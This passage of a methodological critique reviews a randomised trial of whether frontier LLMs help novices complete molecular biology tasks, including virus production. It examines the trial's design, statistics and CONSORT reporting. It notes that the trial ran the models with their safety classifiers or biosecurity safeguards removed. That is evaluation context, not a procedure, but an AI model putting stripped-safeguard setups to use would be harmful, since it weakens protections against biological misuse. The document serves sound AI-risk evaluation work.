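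Participants did their research on laptops and phones that the study provided. In the Internet arm, filters on the devices and the network blocked chatbots and the AI summaries that search engines show above their results. Participants in this arm could still use search engines, YouTube, scientific databases and online textbooks. Both arms could read forums but not post on them, and neither could use email or messaging apps, because a biologist contacted that way might have helped more than any chatbot. The filters could not block all chatbot-written text, since by 2025 some ordinary web pages contained it.

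The filters worked only in the laboratory, where sessions took up 156 hours, about 11% of the eight weeks. Active Site told participants not to study the tasks at home, and told the Internet arm not to use LLMs for help, but could not enforce either rule. It asked people about their AI use in a survey when they finished or left.

| Reported use of AI during the study | People in the Internet arm |
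|---|---|
| Never | 65 |
| Once | 2 |
| Occasionally, in up to 25% of sessions | 2 |
| Often, in more than 25% of sessions | 0 |
| No answer | 7 |

People don't always admit to breaking rules, especially to the organisation that pays them, but a small amount of cheating would make little difference to the measured effect. If an LLM raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, and the four people who admitted using one got the full benefit, the measured gain would average 19 points. If all seven who gave no answer had also used one, it would average about 17. To halve the apparent effect, half the Internet arm would have had to use an LLM as effectively as people who had one in the laboratory every day. Hong and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the four people and reached the same conclusions.

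### What counted as the treatment

The LLM arm started with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and several OpenAI models, including o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. Hong and colleagues chose these companies because their models did best on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory protocols. Participants could switch between models or use several at once. OpenAI's models produced about 42% of the tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process), Gemini 33% and Claude 26%.

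The selection of models changed during the trial. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August, at session 28, and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, at session 35. GPT-5 was available for 12 of the 39 sessions. The RNA task opened only at session 23, so GPT-5 was available for 12 of its 17 possible sessions, and the models available were newer, on average, for that task than for cell culture. The paper dates GPT-5's arrival inconsistently, since a figure caption places it in week five but 7 August was in week seven.

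Adding models during the trial does not bias the comparison between arms, since everyone in the LLM arm got them at the same time and nobody in the Internet arm did. But the trial cannot show what any single model contributed. Comparing people's progress before and after 7 August would not separate the effect of the new models from that of six more weeks of practice. Freezing the selection in June would have defined the intervention more clearly, but the trial would then have tested products that the companies had already replaced.

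A registration can allow for changes in the available models by including a rule, for example that participants will get every new general-purpose model from three named companies on the day of its release. Hong and colleagues define access by family of models, "inclusive but not limited to" examples such as o3, which leaves room for additions. They don't say whether this definition was in the first registration. Before the results, the Frontier Model Forum, one of the funders, described the treatment in *Latest from the FMF* as "a leading multimodal AI model". That may have been loose wording, or the plan may have grown from one model to three companies' models.

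Descriptions of the safeguards differ too. Hong and colleagues write that the models did not have safety classifiers enabled, which are separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. Parry and colleagues say that some relevant models had their biosecurity safeguards removed. Both statements can be true if only some of the models normally came with classifiers. But developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and switching off a classifier does not undo that training, so readers can't tell whether these models refused as rarely as the research version of GPT-4 that OpenAI gave its experts in 2024.

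LLM use also varied widely within the LLM arm. Two of its 77 participants left within 48 hours without using a model, and use among the rest ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. The main comparison includes all 77, so it measures the effect of offering people LLMs, as OpenAI's trial did. Hong and colleagues at one point describe the treatment as access to LLMs "with LLM training", but both arms had the training, so it could not account for any difference between them.

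The team kept AI summaries and similar tools out of the Internet arm as far as it could, although someone who searched the web for laboratory advice in the summer of 2025 would often have seen an AI summary before any ordinary result. This is the right comparison for estimating how much LLMs add to what people could do before LLMs existed, but not for deciding whether a new model adds anything to the AI tools that people already have.

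### Ethics approval, the advisory board and the funders

Advarra, a commercial ethics review board, approved the protocol and every amendment, and a biosafety committee approved the work. Participants gave written consent and completed safety training before they started. The virus used in the trial doesn't cause disease and cannot reproduce by itself, and a laboratory had tested the human cells for pathogens.

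Active Site also had an advisory board of ten people with backgrounds in biosecurity, virology and national security. They advised on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. An ethics board mainly protects participants, so another body has to consider whether a published method or result could help someone who means harm.

The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial. Sentinel Bio is a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the three companies whose models were in the trial. Hong and colleagues state that the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over the design or how the team carried it out.

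That statement doesn't mention publication. Two funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the ten-member board that authorised it. These two members could not have outvoted the others, but either could have blocked the paper if the board needed unanimous agreement. Hong and colleagues don't describe the voting rule or what would have happened if the board had refused. The Frontier Model Forum had already announced the study publicly, so outsiders would have had reason to ask questions if no results had appeared.

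A team running a similar trial could settle this in its registration. The registration could let the board remove hazardous details but commit the team to publishing the number of people in each arm and the primary outcome result, whatever the board decides.

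## The separate analysis plan and the results of the Active Site trial

Active Site registered its statistical analysis plan (SAP) as AsPredicted entry 249463, after the trial had started but before unblinding. The team found no significant difference on the primary outcome. Four of the 77 people in the LLM arm (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the Internet arm (6.6%).

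### Why the analysis plan came later

In medicine, it is normal to write the analysis plan after a trial has started, although this can look suspicious. A team can choose its main outcome before it has any data, but many technical choices depend on things it learns later, such as how many participants drop out and how many succeed.

ICH E9 is the international guideline on statistics in drug trials, and the FDA publishes it for the companies it regulates in the United States. Under it, the protocol sets out the principal features of the analysis, and a separate statistical analysis plan (SAP) can supply the detail. Statisticians may revise the SAP after a blind review, which means looking at the data without knowing who was in which arm, but they should finish before anyone breaks the blind. If the review leads them to change a principal feature, they should also amend the protocol. Only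 analyses in the protocol or its amendments count as confirmatory.

Other guidance sets much the same deadline. *Safeguard Blinding in Data Governance* (2025), a guide from the industry bodies ACRO and TransCelerate, quotes a related guideline under which researchers in double-blind studies finalise the analysis before they reveal the assignments. British trial teams should also finish before unblinding, according to *Statistical Data Analysis*, a page of the UK's Clinical Trials Toolkit. *Statistical Analysis Plans* (Parker, 2025), the procedure of the University of Edinburgh's clinical trials unit, requires a final SAP before database lock, after which nobody may alter the data. It recommends finishing six months earlier, to leave time to amend the protocol, and bars anyone who has seen the assignments from writing the plan.

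An eight-week trial could not meet the six-month condition, but Active Site met the others. Hong and colleagues report that the team wrote the SAP and the analysis code before unblinding. The code specifies points that even a detailed plan can leave vague, such as whether a sample exactly on a threshold passes.

The dates are less well documented. Under ICH E9, a team should keep formal records of when it finished the SAP and when it broke the blind. AsPredicted dates its entries, but Hong and colleagues give only the order of the two events, not the date of unblinding. The independent statistician who held the assignments could have closed this gap by publishing a dated note on the day of release. The full SAP is also on the team's own website, which has the same weakness as the appendix to the first registration.

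### What the trial set out to estimate

Hong and colleagues based the SAP on ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1). The addendum asks researchers to define the effect they want to measure before they choose a method for estimating it. Active Site's primary estimand has five parts:

- the people: adults with minimal laboratory experience
- the treatments: LLMs plus the web, compared with the web alone
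- the outcome: whether a person completed cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production
- the summary: the difference between the two arms' success rates
- the handling of people who stopped, withdrew or broke the rules

The last part concerns what ICH calls intercurrent events, which happen after treatment begins and affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. Active Site used a treatment policy strategy, which counts each person's result whether or not such an event occurred. Someone in the LLM arm who ignored the chatbots or left in the second week still counted as part of that arm.

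ICH treats withdrawal from a study as a cause of missing data, not as an intercurrent event, because a patient who leaves a drug trial may recover at home without the researchers finding out. Hong and colleagues list withdrawal among their intercurrent events, but this causes no problem here because nobody could finish the tasks outside the laboratory. Anyone who left can therefore be counted as a failure without guessing the outcome.

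ICH E9 sometimes allows researchers to exclude patients who never took the medicine from the analysis, but only if knowing their arm could not have influenced the decision not to start. Active Site's participants did know their arm, so the team was right to keep in the analysis the two people who left the LLM arm without using a model.

Specialists still disagree about how many events researchers have to specify in an estimand. EIWG's *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), from a working group on estimands, reports a view that the treatment policy strategy can cover events that nobody listed or knew about, while other strategies require researchers to specify each one. That flexibility suits a trial of commercial AI because the product may change during the trial.

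For its exploratory analyses of speed, Active Site instead used a hypothetical strategy, which estimates how long participants would have taken if nobody had left. This assumes that those who left would have progressed like those who stayed, which is doubtful if struggling participants were more likely to leave.

### Four changes before unblinding

Apart from the new models that the LLM arm received in August, Hong and colleagues report four changes to the original rules, all made before unblinding.

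| Change | When | Reason given | Results it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants could move on from micropipetting with error and variation of up to 10%, instead of 5% | Day 2 of the trial | Few people were succeeding | Who could start later tasks, and when |
| The minimum amount of DNA in the cloning task fell from 5 to 1 microgram | Before anyone submitted a cloning sample | The capacity of the supplied kit | Cloning, primary outcome |
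| The threshold for virus production fell to a fifth of its original level | After the trial ended | Participants received little of the starting DNA | Virus production, primary outcome |
| Fisher's exact test replaced the two-proportion z-test | In the SAP, after the start | Too few successes for the z-test | All P-values for the primary and secondary outcomes |

The cloning change is easy to accept. Nobody had yet submitted a sample, so no result could have prompted it.

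The change on day 2, which eased the standard for passing micropipetting, was a response to results. Anyone who still hadn't met the easier standard by day 10 could move on as well. The same rule applied to both arms, but it may have helped the Internet arm more. The median participant passed micropipetting after about two days in the LLM arm and three in the Internet arm, so a stricter rule would probably have held back more of the Internet arm. If so, the relaxed rule slightly reduced the LLM arm's advantage on later tasks.

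The virus-production threshold deserves the most scrutiny, because the team lowered it when all the samples were in. Active Site set the new level to match what its own staff could achieve, which is a sensible yardstick because it doesn't depend on participants' results. The change also can't have created the null result on the primary outcome under Fisher's test. Lowering a threshold only adds successes, so at the original level the LLM arm would have had at most four. Even if all four had still passed and all five in the Internet arm had failed, the one-sided P-value would have been 0.062. (The old z-test would have given 0.022 in that extreme and unlikely case.)

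The change could matter more for virus production as a separate outcome. Fourteen people in the LLM arm and nine in the Internet arm passed at the lower threshold. Hong and colleagues don't report how many would have passed at the original threshold, though this would have taken only one extra line in a table.

The lower threshold also meant that more people in the LLM arm succeeded at virus production (14) than reached its milestone (10), which was supposed to be easier and relied on a different measurement. At least four people therefore succeeded without reaching what was meant to be the halfway point.

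Another inconsistency in the paper looks like a fifth change. In their overview, Hong and colleagues describe success at cell culture as three rounds with more than 85% living cells, but in their methods they accept 70% in the first round. They report no amendment on this point, so the overview is probably a simplification.

### What analysts can learn while blinded

The team says it dropped the z-test because there were so few successes. It must therefore have known roughly how many people had succeeded overall when it finished the analysis plan. ICH E9 allows this, and also lets researchers increase the sample size if pooled data show that events are rarer than expected. Active Site couldn't add participants because it had randomised everyone in one batch and the trial had a fixed end date.

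If the planning assumptions had been right, about 45 of the 153 participants would have completed the core tasks, but only nine did. Even if all nine had been in the LLM arm, the gap between the arms would have been 11.7 percentage points, just over half of the 21.6 points in the plan. So the team could have known from the total alone, before unblinding, that the effect it had designed the trial to detect had not appeared.

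Changing a rule on the basis of pooled data doesn't by itself produce false positives. If LLMs made no difference to anyone, each person would have had the same result in either arm, and randomisation would have decided only which label that result carried. If analysts choose a threshold without seeing the labels, the labels are still random, so Fisher's test will still give a false positive at most 5% of the time.

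The argument fails if the people who make the change know or can guess which arm each score came from. If they can also see the distribution of scores, they can find the threshold that best separates the arms. Even an overheard remark that one room was doing badly could be enough. There is no reason to think this happened in Active Site's trial, where the two unblinded coordinators had no role in the design or analysis.

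A blinded change can also unintentionally alter the size of the effect, as the day-2 rule may have done. Lowering a threshold until nearly everyone passes would hide a real benefit, as would raising it until nobody passes.

### The primary outcome under both tests

The two-proportion z-test divides the gap between the success rates by its standard error:

z = (4/77 − 5/76) / √(0.0588 × 0.9412 × (1/77 + 1/76)) ≈ −0.36

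Here 0.0588 is the success rate across both arms, nine of 153. The normal curve gives a one-sided P-value of 0.64. Fisher's exact test takes the nine successes as fixed and gives the probability that a random draw would put four or more of them in the LLM arm. That probability is 0.759, the figure Hong and colleagues report.

The two tests differ because successes come in whole numbers. If the nine successes were split at random between the arms, exactly four would fall in the LLM arm about a quarter of the time. Fisher's test includes all of that probability in its p-value, while the z-test, which uses a smooth curve, effectively includes about half. A common rule of thumb is to use the z-test only when each arm can expect at least five successes and five failures. Here each arm could expect about 4.5 successes, so the change of test was narrowly justified.

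The choice of test made no difference to the conclusion. Both tests gave a one-sided P-value above 0.5, which means that the result pointed the opposite way from the prediction. The difference between the arms was −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to 6.9). The registered estimand is this difference, but the abstract and the main figure give ratios instead. The risk ratio was 0.79 (interval 0.24 to 2.62). In the per-protocol set, with 64 people in each arm, the ratio was almost identical (0.80), because everyone who completed the core tasks had also met the attendance rule.

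### How low success rates reduced the trial's power

Hong and colleagues calculated the sample size from simulated success rates for the three core tasks. They assumed a correlation of 0.40 between success at cell culture and success at virus production, and treated cloning as independent of both. For the Internet arm, the chance of succeeding at all three was then:

(0.53 × 0.42 + 0.40 × √(0.53 × 0.47 × 0.42 × 0.58)) × 0.585 ≈ 0.188

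The same formula gives 39.4% for the LLM arm, one percentage point less than the 40.4% in the paper. With the published rates, a one-sided test at the 5% level and 90% power, the number of people per arm comes to:

[1.645 × √(2 × 0.296 × 0.704) + 1.282 × √(0.188 × 0.812 + 0.404 × 0.596)]² / 0.216² ≈ 75

The average of the two success rates is 0.296, and the difference between them is 0.216. With 39.4%, the calculation would have given about 82 people per group, and with a two-sided test about 92. Active Site aimed for 160 people in total, to allow for dropouts, and enrolled 153.

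Extra recruits don't fully make up for dropouts when a trial counts dropouts as failures. ICH E9 warns that researchers may need to assume a smaller effect if they plan to use the full analysis set. In this trial, 25 people (16%) left early or missed too many sessions. If everyone else had succeeded at the planned rates and all 25 had failed, the power would have been about 82% instead of 90%.

The larger problem was that the tasks were much harder than expected.

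| Task | Planned, Internet | Planned, LLM | Observed, Internet | Observed, LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The plan was almost exactly right about how beginners without LLMs would do at cell culture, yet Hong and colleagues write in the paper's discussion section that success at this task was much higher than they had anticipated. For cloning and virus production, the plan overestimated success by a factor of three or more.

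Active Site was also wrong about where LLMs would help. It expected the largest benefit in cloning (27 percentage points) and the smallest in cell culture (5 points), but cell culture showed the largest gain and cloning showed none. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for cloning. People in the LLM arm asked for materials sooner, but they were no quicker to ask for the right ones.

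Low success rates reduce power because there are fewer successes to compare. With five successes in the Internet arm, the LLM arm would have needed 13 to reach significance, more than three times as many as it had. Hong and colleagues estimate that, given the Internet arm's success rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling. These figures are close to the power of the z-test that the team had abandoned, but an exact calculation for Fisher's test gives roughly 24% and 59%.

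A doubling of the odds would have meant a success rate of about 12% in the LLM arm, against 6.6% in the other arm. So if the LLM had nearly doubled the number of beginners who completed the whole sequence, the trial would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the effect. To detect a true doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, with 90% power, Active Site would have needed about 350 people per arm.

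A larger pilot would have been the cheapest protection. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots and longer trials. Experience elsewhere wouldn't have helped much, since even Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected about twice as many successes in the Internet arm as there were.

### The individual tasks

The secondary outcomes were the success rates for cell culture, cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Micropipetting was a preliminary task, not a registered secondary outcome. The percentages below come from Active Site's summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and the other figures come from Hong and colleagues. All the figures cover the full analysis set, and the P-values are one-sided.

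| Task | Internet arm | LLM arm | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

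None of these differences is significant, but the cell culture result depends on the analysis set. In the per-protocol set, 51 of 64 people in the LLM arm succeeded (79.7%), compared with 40 of 64 in the Internet arm (62.5%; P = 0.025).

To qualify for the per-protocol set, participants had to attend at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finish all five tasks early, and also use the web or an LLM at least once. An independent committee of three applied these rules without knowing who was in which arm. The rules excluded 12 people from the Internet arm and 13 from the LLM arm, including two from each arm who had succeeded at cell culture. The exclusions didn't obviously favour either arm, but because most of the people removed had failed at cell culture, the gap between the arms' success rates widened from 13.6 to 17.2 percentage points.

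Comparing only the people who stayed is still risky, because an LLM might keep struggling beginners interested, or frustrate people into leaving, and the remaining groups would then no longer be alike. ICH's 2019 addendum treats a simple per-protocol analysis as a biased way to study protocol violations and suggests that a well-chosen estimand could do better. Active Site had registered the full analysis set as the basis for its conclusions and the per-protocol set as support, so the conclusions should rest on the full-set result of 0.059.

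The change of test also affects the cell culture result. On the full analysis set, the original z-test gives a one-sided P-value of 0.042, below the 5% threshold. If the first registration applied the z-test to secondary outcomes, switching to Fisher's test turned a significant result into a non-significant one. The reason for the switch doesn't apply to cell culture, where 95 people succeeded, enough for the z-test to work well. But the team chose Fisher's test while blinded and applied it to every outcome, which is better than picking a test for each outcome after seeing the results.

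None of these P-values would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the four secondary outcomes, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. The smallest P-value in either analysis set is 0.025, which would be significant only with a correction for at most two outcomes.

Hong and colleagues decided in advance not to correct for multiple comparisons, reasoning that each outcome reflects a separate laboratory skill and that a correction would be "overly conservative". This argument is fair for a reader who only wants to know whether LLMs help with cell culture, but not for one who looks down the table for the most promising result. If an assistant has no effect, four independent tests at the 5% threshold give at least one false positive 18.5% of the time, and the more distinct the skills are, the closer the tests come to being independent. OpenAI's 2024 warning about the consequences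 of false negatives is a better argument for leaving the threshold alone.

In their discussion, Hong and colleagues state that LLM access "did improve cell culture performance". They base this partly on the exploratory analysis of speed. If people who never succeeded are counted as having taken the full 53 days, the LLM arm averaged 33.3 days and the Internet arm 39.3 (P = 0.02). Among people who succeeded, the median number of attempts was also lower in the LLM arm, at three compared with four in the Internet arm. But every additional person who succeeds also lowers the arm's average time, so speed is not independent evidence of success.

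The results on speed also depend on the method. For micropipetting, a test that compares the two arms' whole curves of success over time gives a one-sided P-value of 0.016, while a comparison of average times gives 0.36. Hong and colleagues report no significant difference in speed for any task other than cell culture, but this is true only of the average times.

Cell culture is therefore the task where these LLMs most plausibly helped. However, the evidence is a secondary outcome that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the team had expected the least benefit in this task. Confirming the benefit would require another trial.

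The LLM arm also had higher success rates than the Internet arm on the registered milestones for cell culture (75% vs. 64%), cloning (29% vs. 24%) and RNA quantification (18% vs. 9%), though again the differences were not statistically significant. About 13% of each arm reached the virus-production milestone.

The SAP also specified tests of whether the effect of LLMs on cell culture depended on a person's reasoning ability, biology experience or previous use of LLMs. None of these tests was significant, but a trial of this size could have detected only very large differences. People with higher reasoning scores did better whichever arm they were in, with each standard deviation increase in score associated with 1.9 times the odds of success (P = 0.003).

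### The pooled Bayesian estimate

Hong and colleagues chose two further analyses after seeing the results. The main one combines all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from an assumed range of plausible effects and updates it with the data. Each participant has a skill level, and each task has its own difficulty and its own LLM effect. The model assumes that the five LLM effects resemble one another, so an imprecise estimate for one task moves towards the average of the others (partial pooling).

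It makes sense to include individual skill in the model because the same few people did well across tasks. If success at cloning and at virus production had been unrelated, about two people in each arm would have succeeded at both, but at least five did in one arm and at least four in the other. Hong and colleagues compared four models by how well each predicted data it had not used, and the two that included individual skill did far better than the two that did not. There was little difference between the model with partial pooling and the one that estimated each task separately.

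The chosen model estimates a risk ratio of 1.32 for completing the three core tasks, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35 (if the model is right, the true value has a 95% probability of being in this range). For a new, "typical" task of the same kind, it estimates a risk ratio of 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that LLMs help.

The estimate of 1.32 covers the same sequence of tasks for which the trial observed 0.79. The statistical model reverses the direction because it gives little weight to nine successes and also uses results from the individual tasks, where the LLM arm usually did better. This is reasonable, but the result depends on the assumption that LLMs affect all five tasks similarly. The LLMs kept making mistakes on cloning, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

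Generalising to a typical task requires the further assumption that the five tasks behave like a random sample of reverse-genetics work, but Active Site chose them partly for safety and convenience. Five tasks also provide little information about how much the effect varies between tasks, so the width of the interval depends partly on the starting assumptions.

The 1.42 is best used as a rough estimate for planning the next trial. It is better than a single favourable comparison would have been, because Hong and colleagues chose the model by its predictive accuracy, reported the results of the other three and published the code. But under ICH E9, an analysis that nobody specified in advance can't be confirmatory, and the interval includes no effect and some harm. Even under the model's assumptions, there is about a one in seven chance that LLMs don't help with a typical task.

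Active Site could have made the pooled estimate much more credible with almost no extra work. When the team wrote the SAP, it knew that successes were rare and changed the test in response. It could have registered the pooled model as a secondary analysis at the same time, before anyone knew which arm had done better. The calculation would have been the same, but readers would have known that the disappointing main result had not prompted it.

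### Progress step by step

For the other analysis, Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, from starting a task to completing it. For every step except the final one in cloning, more people reached it in the LLM arm than in the other arm, which makes 21 of 22. The figure in Active Site's own summary is 16 of 17 steps.

Leading on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it appears, because the steps are not independent. A person has to reach the third step of a task before the fourth, so an arm that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead. The same people also attempted all four tasks, so the result is closer to four overlapping comparisons than to 22 independent ones.

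The early steps are also the least convincing measures of progress. Participants complete the first step of each task by reporting that they have started it, and those with a chatbot may start sooner simply because it gives them a list of instructions. In cloning and virus production, the next step is requesting materials, which counts even if the materials are the wrong ones. Getting through these steps faster may be a real benefit, but it is still far from making a virus.

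One step in the later analysis also differs from the registered milestone for virus production. The milestone required more than 25% of cells to take up the new DNA, but the step requires only 5%. The LLM arm was marginally behind at the higher threshold and ahead at the lower one. Hong and colleagues don't explain why the thresholds differ. They may have needed a lower one because some people had succeeded at the task without reaching the milestone, but registering a single threshold would have made an explanation unnecessary.

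Hong and colleagues quantified the pattern by modelling the furthest step that each person reached. The model assumes that, within a task, LLMs multiply the odds of getting past every step by the same factor, which it estimates as an odds ratio. The estimated probability that LLMs helped ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks. The assumption fits cloning poorly, because the LLM arm led until the last step and then fell behind.

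This analysis is good evidence about where beginners got stuck, and it makes a modest benefit in the early stages more likely than not. It can't support a claim that LLMs help people finish. A future team could define each step exactly and register the steps as a scale before the trial, so that the outcome doesn't depend on a handful of people completing everything.

Participants' opinions on whether LLMs helped were also inconclusive. Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Between weeks two and eight, those without LLMs became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them, while those with LLMs became less convinced that LLMs had helped.

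## Checking the Active Site report against CONSORT 2025

Active Site says in its paper that the study "satisfies the requirements set forth by the CONSORT-2025 guidelines". CONSORT is a public list of what a trial report should contain, so anyone can check this claim. The paper covers most of the list, some of it unusually well. The main gaps concern participants' individual results, harms, and the interests of the people and companies involved.

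### How experts chose the items

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) grew out of two efforts in 1994 to improve medical trial reports. It first appeared in 1996 and was revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025. For the current version, described in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) began with the 2010 checklist, collected published criticisms of it and evidence on bias in trials, and drew up a list of possible changes. They then ran a Delphi survey, in which people rate proposals over several rounds. It had 317 respondents in the first round and 290 in the third.

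Thirty experts discussed the results over two days in March 2023. They held anonymous polls where opinions differed, but set no minimum level of support for an item. A smaller group then settled the wording. The checklist is therefore informed expert opinion. The experts had healthcare in mind, so a team studying chatbots in a laboratory has to adapt some items.

Five medical journals published CONSORT 2025 in April 2025 (Hopewell et al., 2025). Active Site held its first laboratory session about ten weeks later, so the team had time to plan its record-keeping around the new items.

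### What the 2025 revision changed

The revision added seven items:

- where and how readers can get participant-level data and code
- the authors' conflicts of interest
- how patients or the public helped with the trial
- which sites and staff were eligible to deliver the treatment
- how the team defined and assessed harms
- who is in each analysis, and how the team handled missing data
- how staff delivered the treatment in practice

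Hopewell and colleagues also rewrote three items. Reports should now say where to find the statistical analysis plan as well as the protocol, list important changes made after the trial began (including unplanned outcomes and analyses), and give the number of people analysed for each outcome. They merged the item on whether the findings apply elsewhere into the one on limitations. A new section on open science covers registration, plans, data sharing, funding and conflicts of interest.

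The checklist comes with a flow diagram that tracks participants through enrolment, assignment, follow-up and analysis, so readers can quickly see if anyone is unaccounted for between stages. For the yeast trial, the diagram would start with everyone who applied and the reasons some did not join. It would then split into two arms of 75 students, show that eight stopped attending in one and five in the other, and end with all 75 analysed in each.

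Active Site's enrolment table gives the numbers for the last part of a CONSORT flow diagram. It lists 77 and 76 people assigned to the two arms, and 64 per arm in the per-protocol set. It doesn't show how many people applied or break down the 25 exclusions by reason.

### SPIRIT and the extensions

The companion guideline for protocols is SPIRIT (Standard Protocol Items: Recommendations for Interventional Trials), which dates from 2013. The SPIRIT and CONSORT groups merged in 2020 and revised both guidelines together. SPIRIT 2025 has 34 items and a timetable of when staff enrol, treat and assess participants. Because its wording now matches CONSORT's more closely, a reader can compare a protocol with the final report item by item. Following SPIRIT would have required Active Site to decide in advance how to record harms and share data, two of the weaker points in its report.

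Hopewell and colleagues list 19 CONSORT extensions for particular designs and treatments. The extension for pilot trials would suit the ten-person study at Los Alamos, and the extension for trials that randomise whole groups would suit RAND's comparison of twelve teams.

CONSORT-AI, an extension from 2020, is meant for clinical trials of treatments that involve AI, such as software that reads a patient's scan, so it only partly fits Active Site's trial of chatbots. It adds items on the algorithm's version, its input data, the expertise its users need and the errors it makes. In the trials it is meant for, the patient is the participant, and the doctor who uses the software helps to deliver the treatment. In Active Site's trial, the user was the participant and there was no patient. The items on versions and errors still apply, but those on selecting patients' data have no real equivalent.

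CONSORT-SPI (2018), the extension for social and psychological interventions, is a better fit because a chatbot that advises a beginner works more like a tutor than a drug. The extension is for trials of interventions such as teaching programmes and counselling, whose effect depends on how people use them. It covers how much participants took up the intervention, what incentives they received and whether the intervention's developer had any part in the trial, which is especially relevant to AI companies.

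A team running a trial like Active Site's should therefore use CONSORT 2025 as its main checklist, and add CONSORT-SPI and the CONSORT-AI items on model versions and errors. STREAM can cover the rest of the model description. CONSORT-SPI and CONSORT-AI build on the 2010 checklist, so their item numbers don't match those in CONSORT 2025. Hopewell and colleagues recommend using the existing extensions until their developers update them.

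### The item-by-item check

The table compares twelve parts of the checklist with Active Site's paper and its supplement.

| Topic and item | Information required | What Active Site provides | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title (1a) | Identification as a randomised trial | The abstract calls it a randomised controlled trial | The title does not |
| Registration (2) | Registry, number, web address and date | AsPredicted numbers for the trial and the SAP, and their order relative to the start and unblinding | No registration dates |
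| Protocol and SAP (3) | Where readers can find both | Links to the SAP and to an appendix to the first registration | No link to the protocol that the ethics board approved |
| Data and code (4) | Where and how readers can get participant-level data, code and other materials | Public code for the random assignment and the analyses | No statement about participant-level data |
| Funding (5a) | Sources, and the funders' role in design, conduct, analysis and reporting | Three funders, consulted on design but without authority over design or implementation | Role in analysis not stated; two funders had seats on the board that authorised publication |
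| Conflicts of interest (5b) | Authors' financial and other interests | One sentence declaring none | Nothing on the interests of the authors' employers |
| Changes (10) | Important changes after the start, with reasons | Four changes, each with a reason | No virus-production results at the original threshold |
| Intervention (13, 24a) | Enough detail to repeat it, and what each arm actually received | Devices, permitted websites, models, dates of new models, amount of use | Some models named only by family; no settings |
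| Harms (15, 27) | How the team defined and assessed harms, and all harms in each arm | Safety precautions and a workload questionnaire | No definition or count in the methods or the supplement's tables |
| Blinding (20) | Who did not know the assignments, and how the team kept them from knowing | Roles, secret codes and mixed batches of samples | Position of the safety officers unclear |
| Analysis populations (21b, 21c) | Who is in each analysis, and how the team handled missing data | Full analysis set and per-protocol set, with results for both | The methods don't state outright that people who left count as failures |
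| Registered and post-hoc results (21d, 28) | A clear distinction between them | The abstract labels the pooled model post-hoc | The abstract doesn't label the step-by-step model |

Adding a few words would close several of these gaps. In their longer explanation of the guideline, Hopewell and colleagues advise putting "randomised" in the title because database indexers may otherwise misclassify the study. Active Site's title, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, omits the word and could also describe a survey or a benchmark.

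The description of the intervention is harder to complete. An outsider could buy the same laptops and block the same websites, but could not easily obtain the same models without their safety classifiers, and companies regularly withdraw old models, so no report could make this trial fully repeatable. Active Site partly compensates by recording how participants used the models. For example, 40% of the LLM arm never uploaded an image for analysis, although a photograph of unhealthy cells might have been one of the more useful things to show a chatbot.

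The supplement also reports a difference in education that the main text does not mention. In the LLM arm, 15 of the 77 participants (19%) had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with seven of the 76 (9%) in the Internet arm. The two arms had similar laboratory experience, and randomisation can produce a difference like this by chance. If degrees helped, the difference would have slightly favoured the LLM arm. CONSORT includes a table of baseline characteristics so that readers can judge such differences for themselves.

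Active Site calls the three-person committee that decided who belonged in the per-protocol set independent, but the paper also thanks one of its members for help with the study's design and operations. This probably made no difference, because the committee didn't know the group assignments and applied numerical rules. Still, the paper should specify what the committee was independent of.

### A claim without a checklist

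Hopewell and colleagues strongly recommend that authors submit a completed checklist showing where in the manuscript they address each item. Active Site's paper doesn't include one. None of the 19 tables in its supplement is a CONSORT checklist, and the section on available documents links only to the SAP and the appendix to the registration. The reference list also omits the guideline.

The 30 items don't include providing a completed checklist, so its absence doesn't make the claim false. A medical journal might have asked for one, but Active Site released the paper as a preprint. Completing the checklist would have been the easiest way to find the other gaps, since whoever filled it in would have had to write a page number beside "harms" or record that there wasn't one.

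The claim's wording is also slightly inaccurate. CONSORT covers how to report a study, not how to run one, so only a report can satisfy it.

### Participant-level data

Active Site published its registered and post-hoc analysis code, with instructions for reproducing the analyses. The paper doesn't mention a data file, but the code repository may include one, since reproducing the analyses requires the data.

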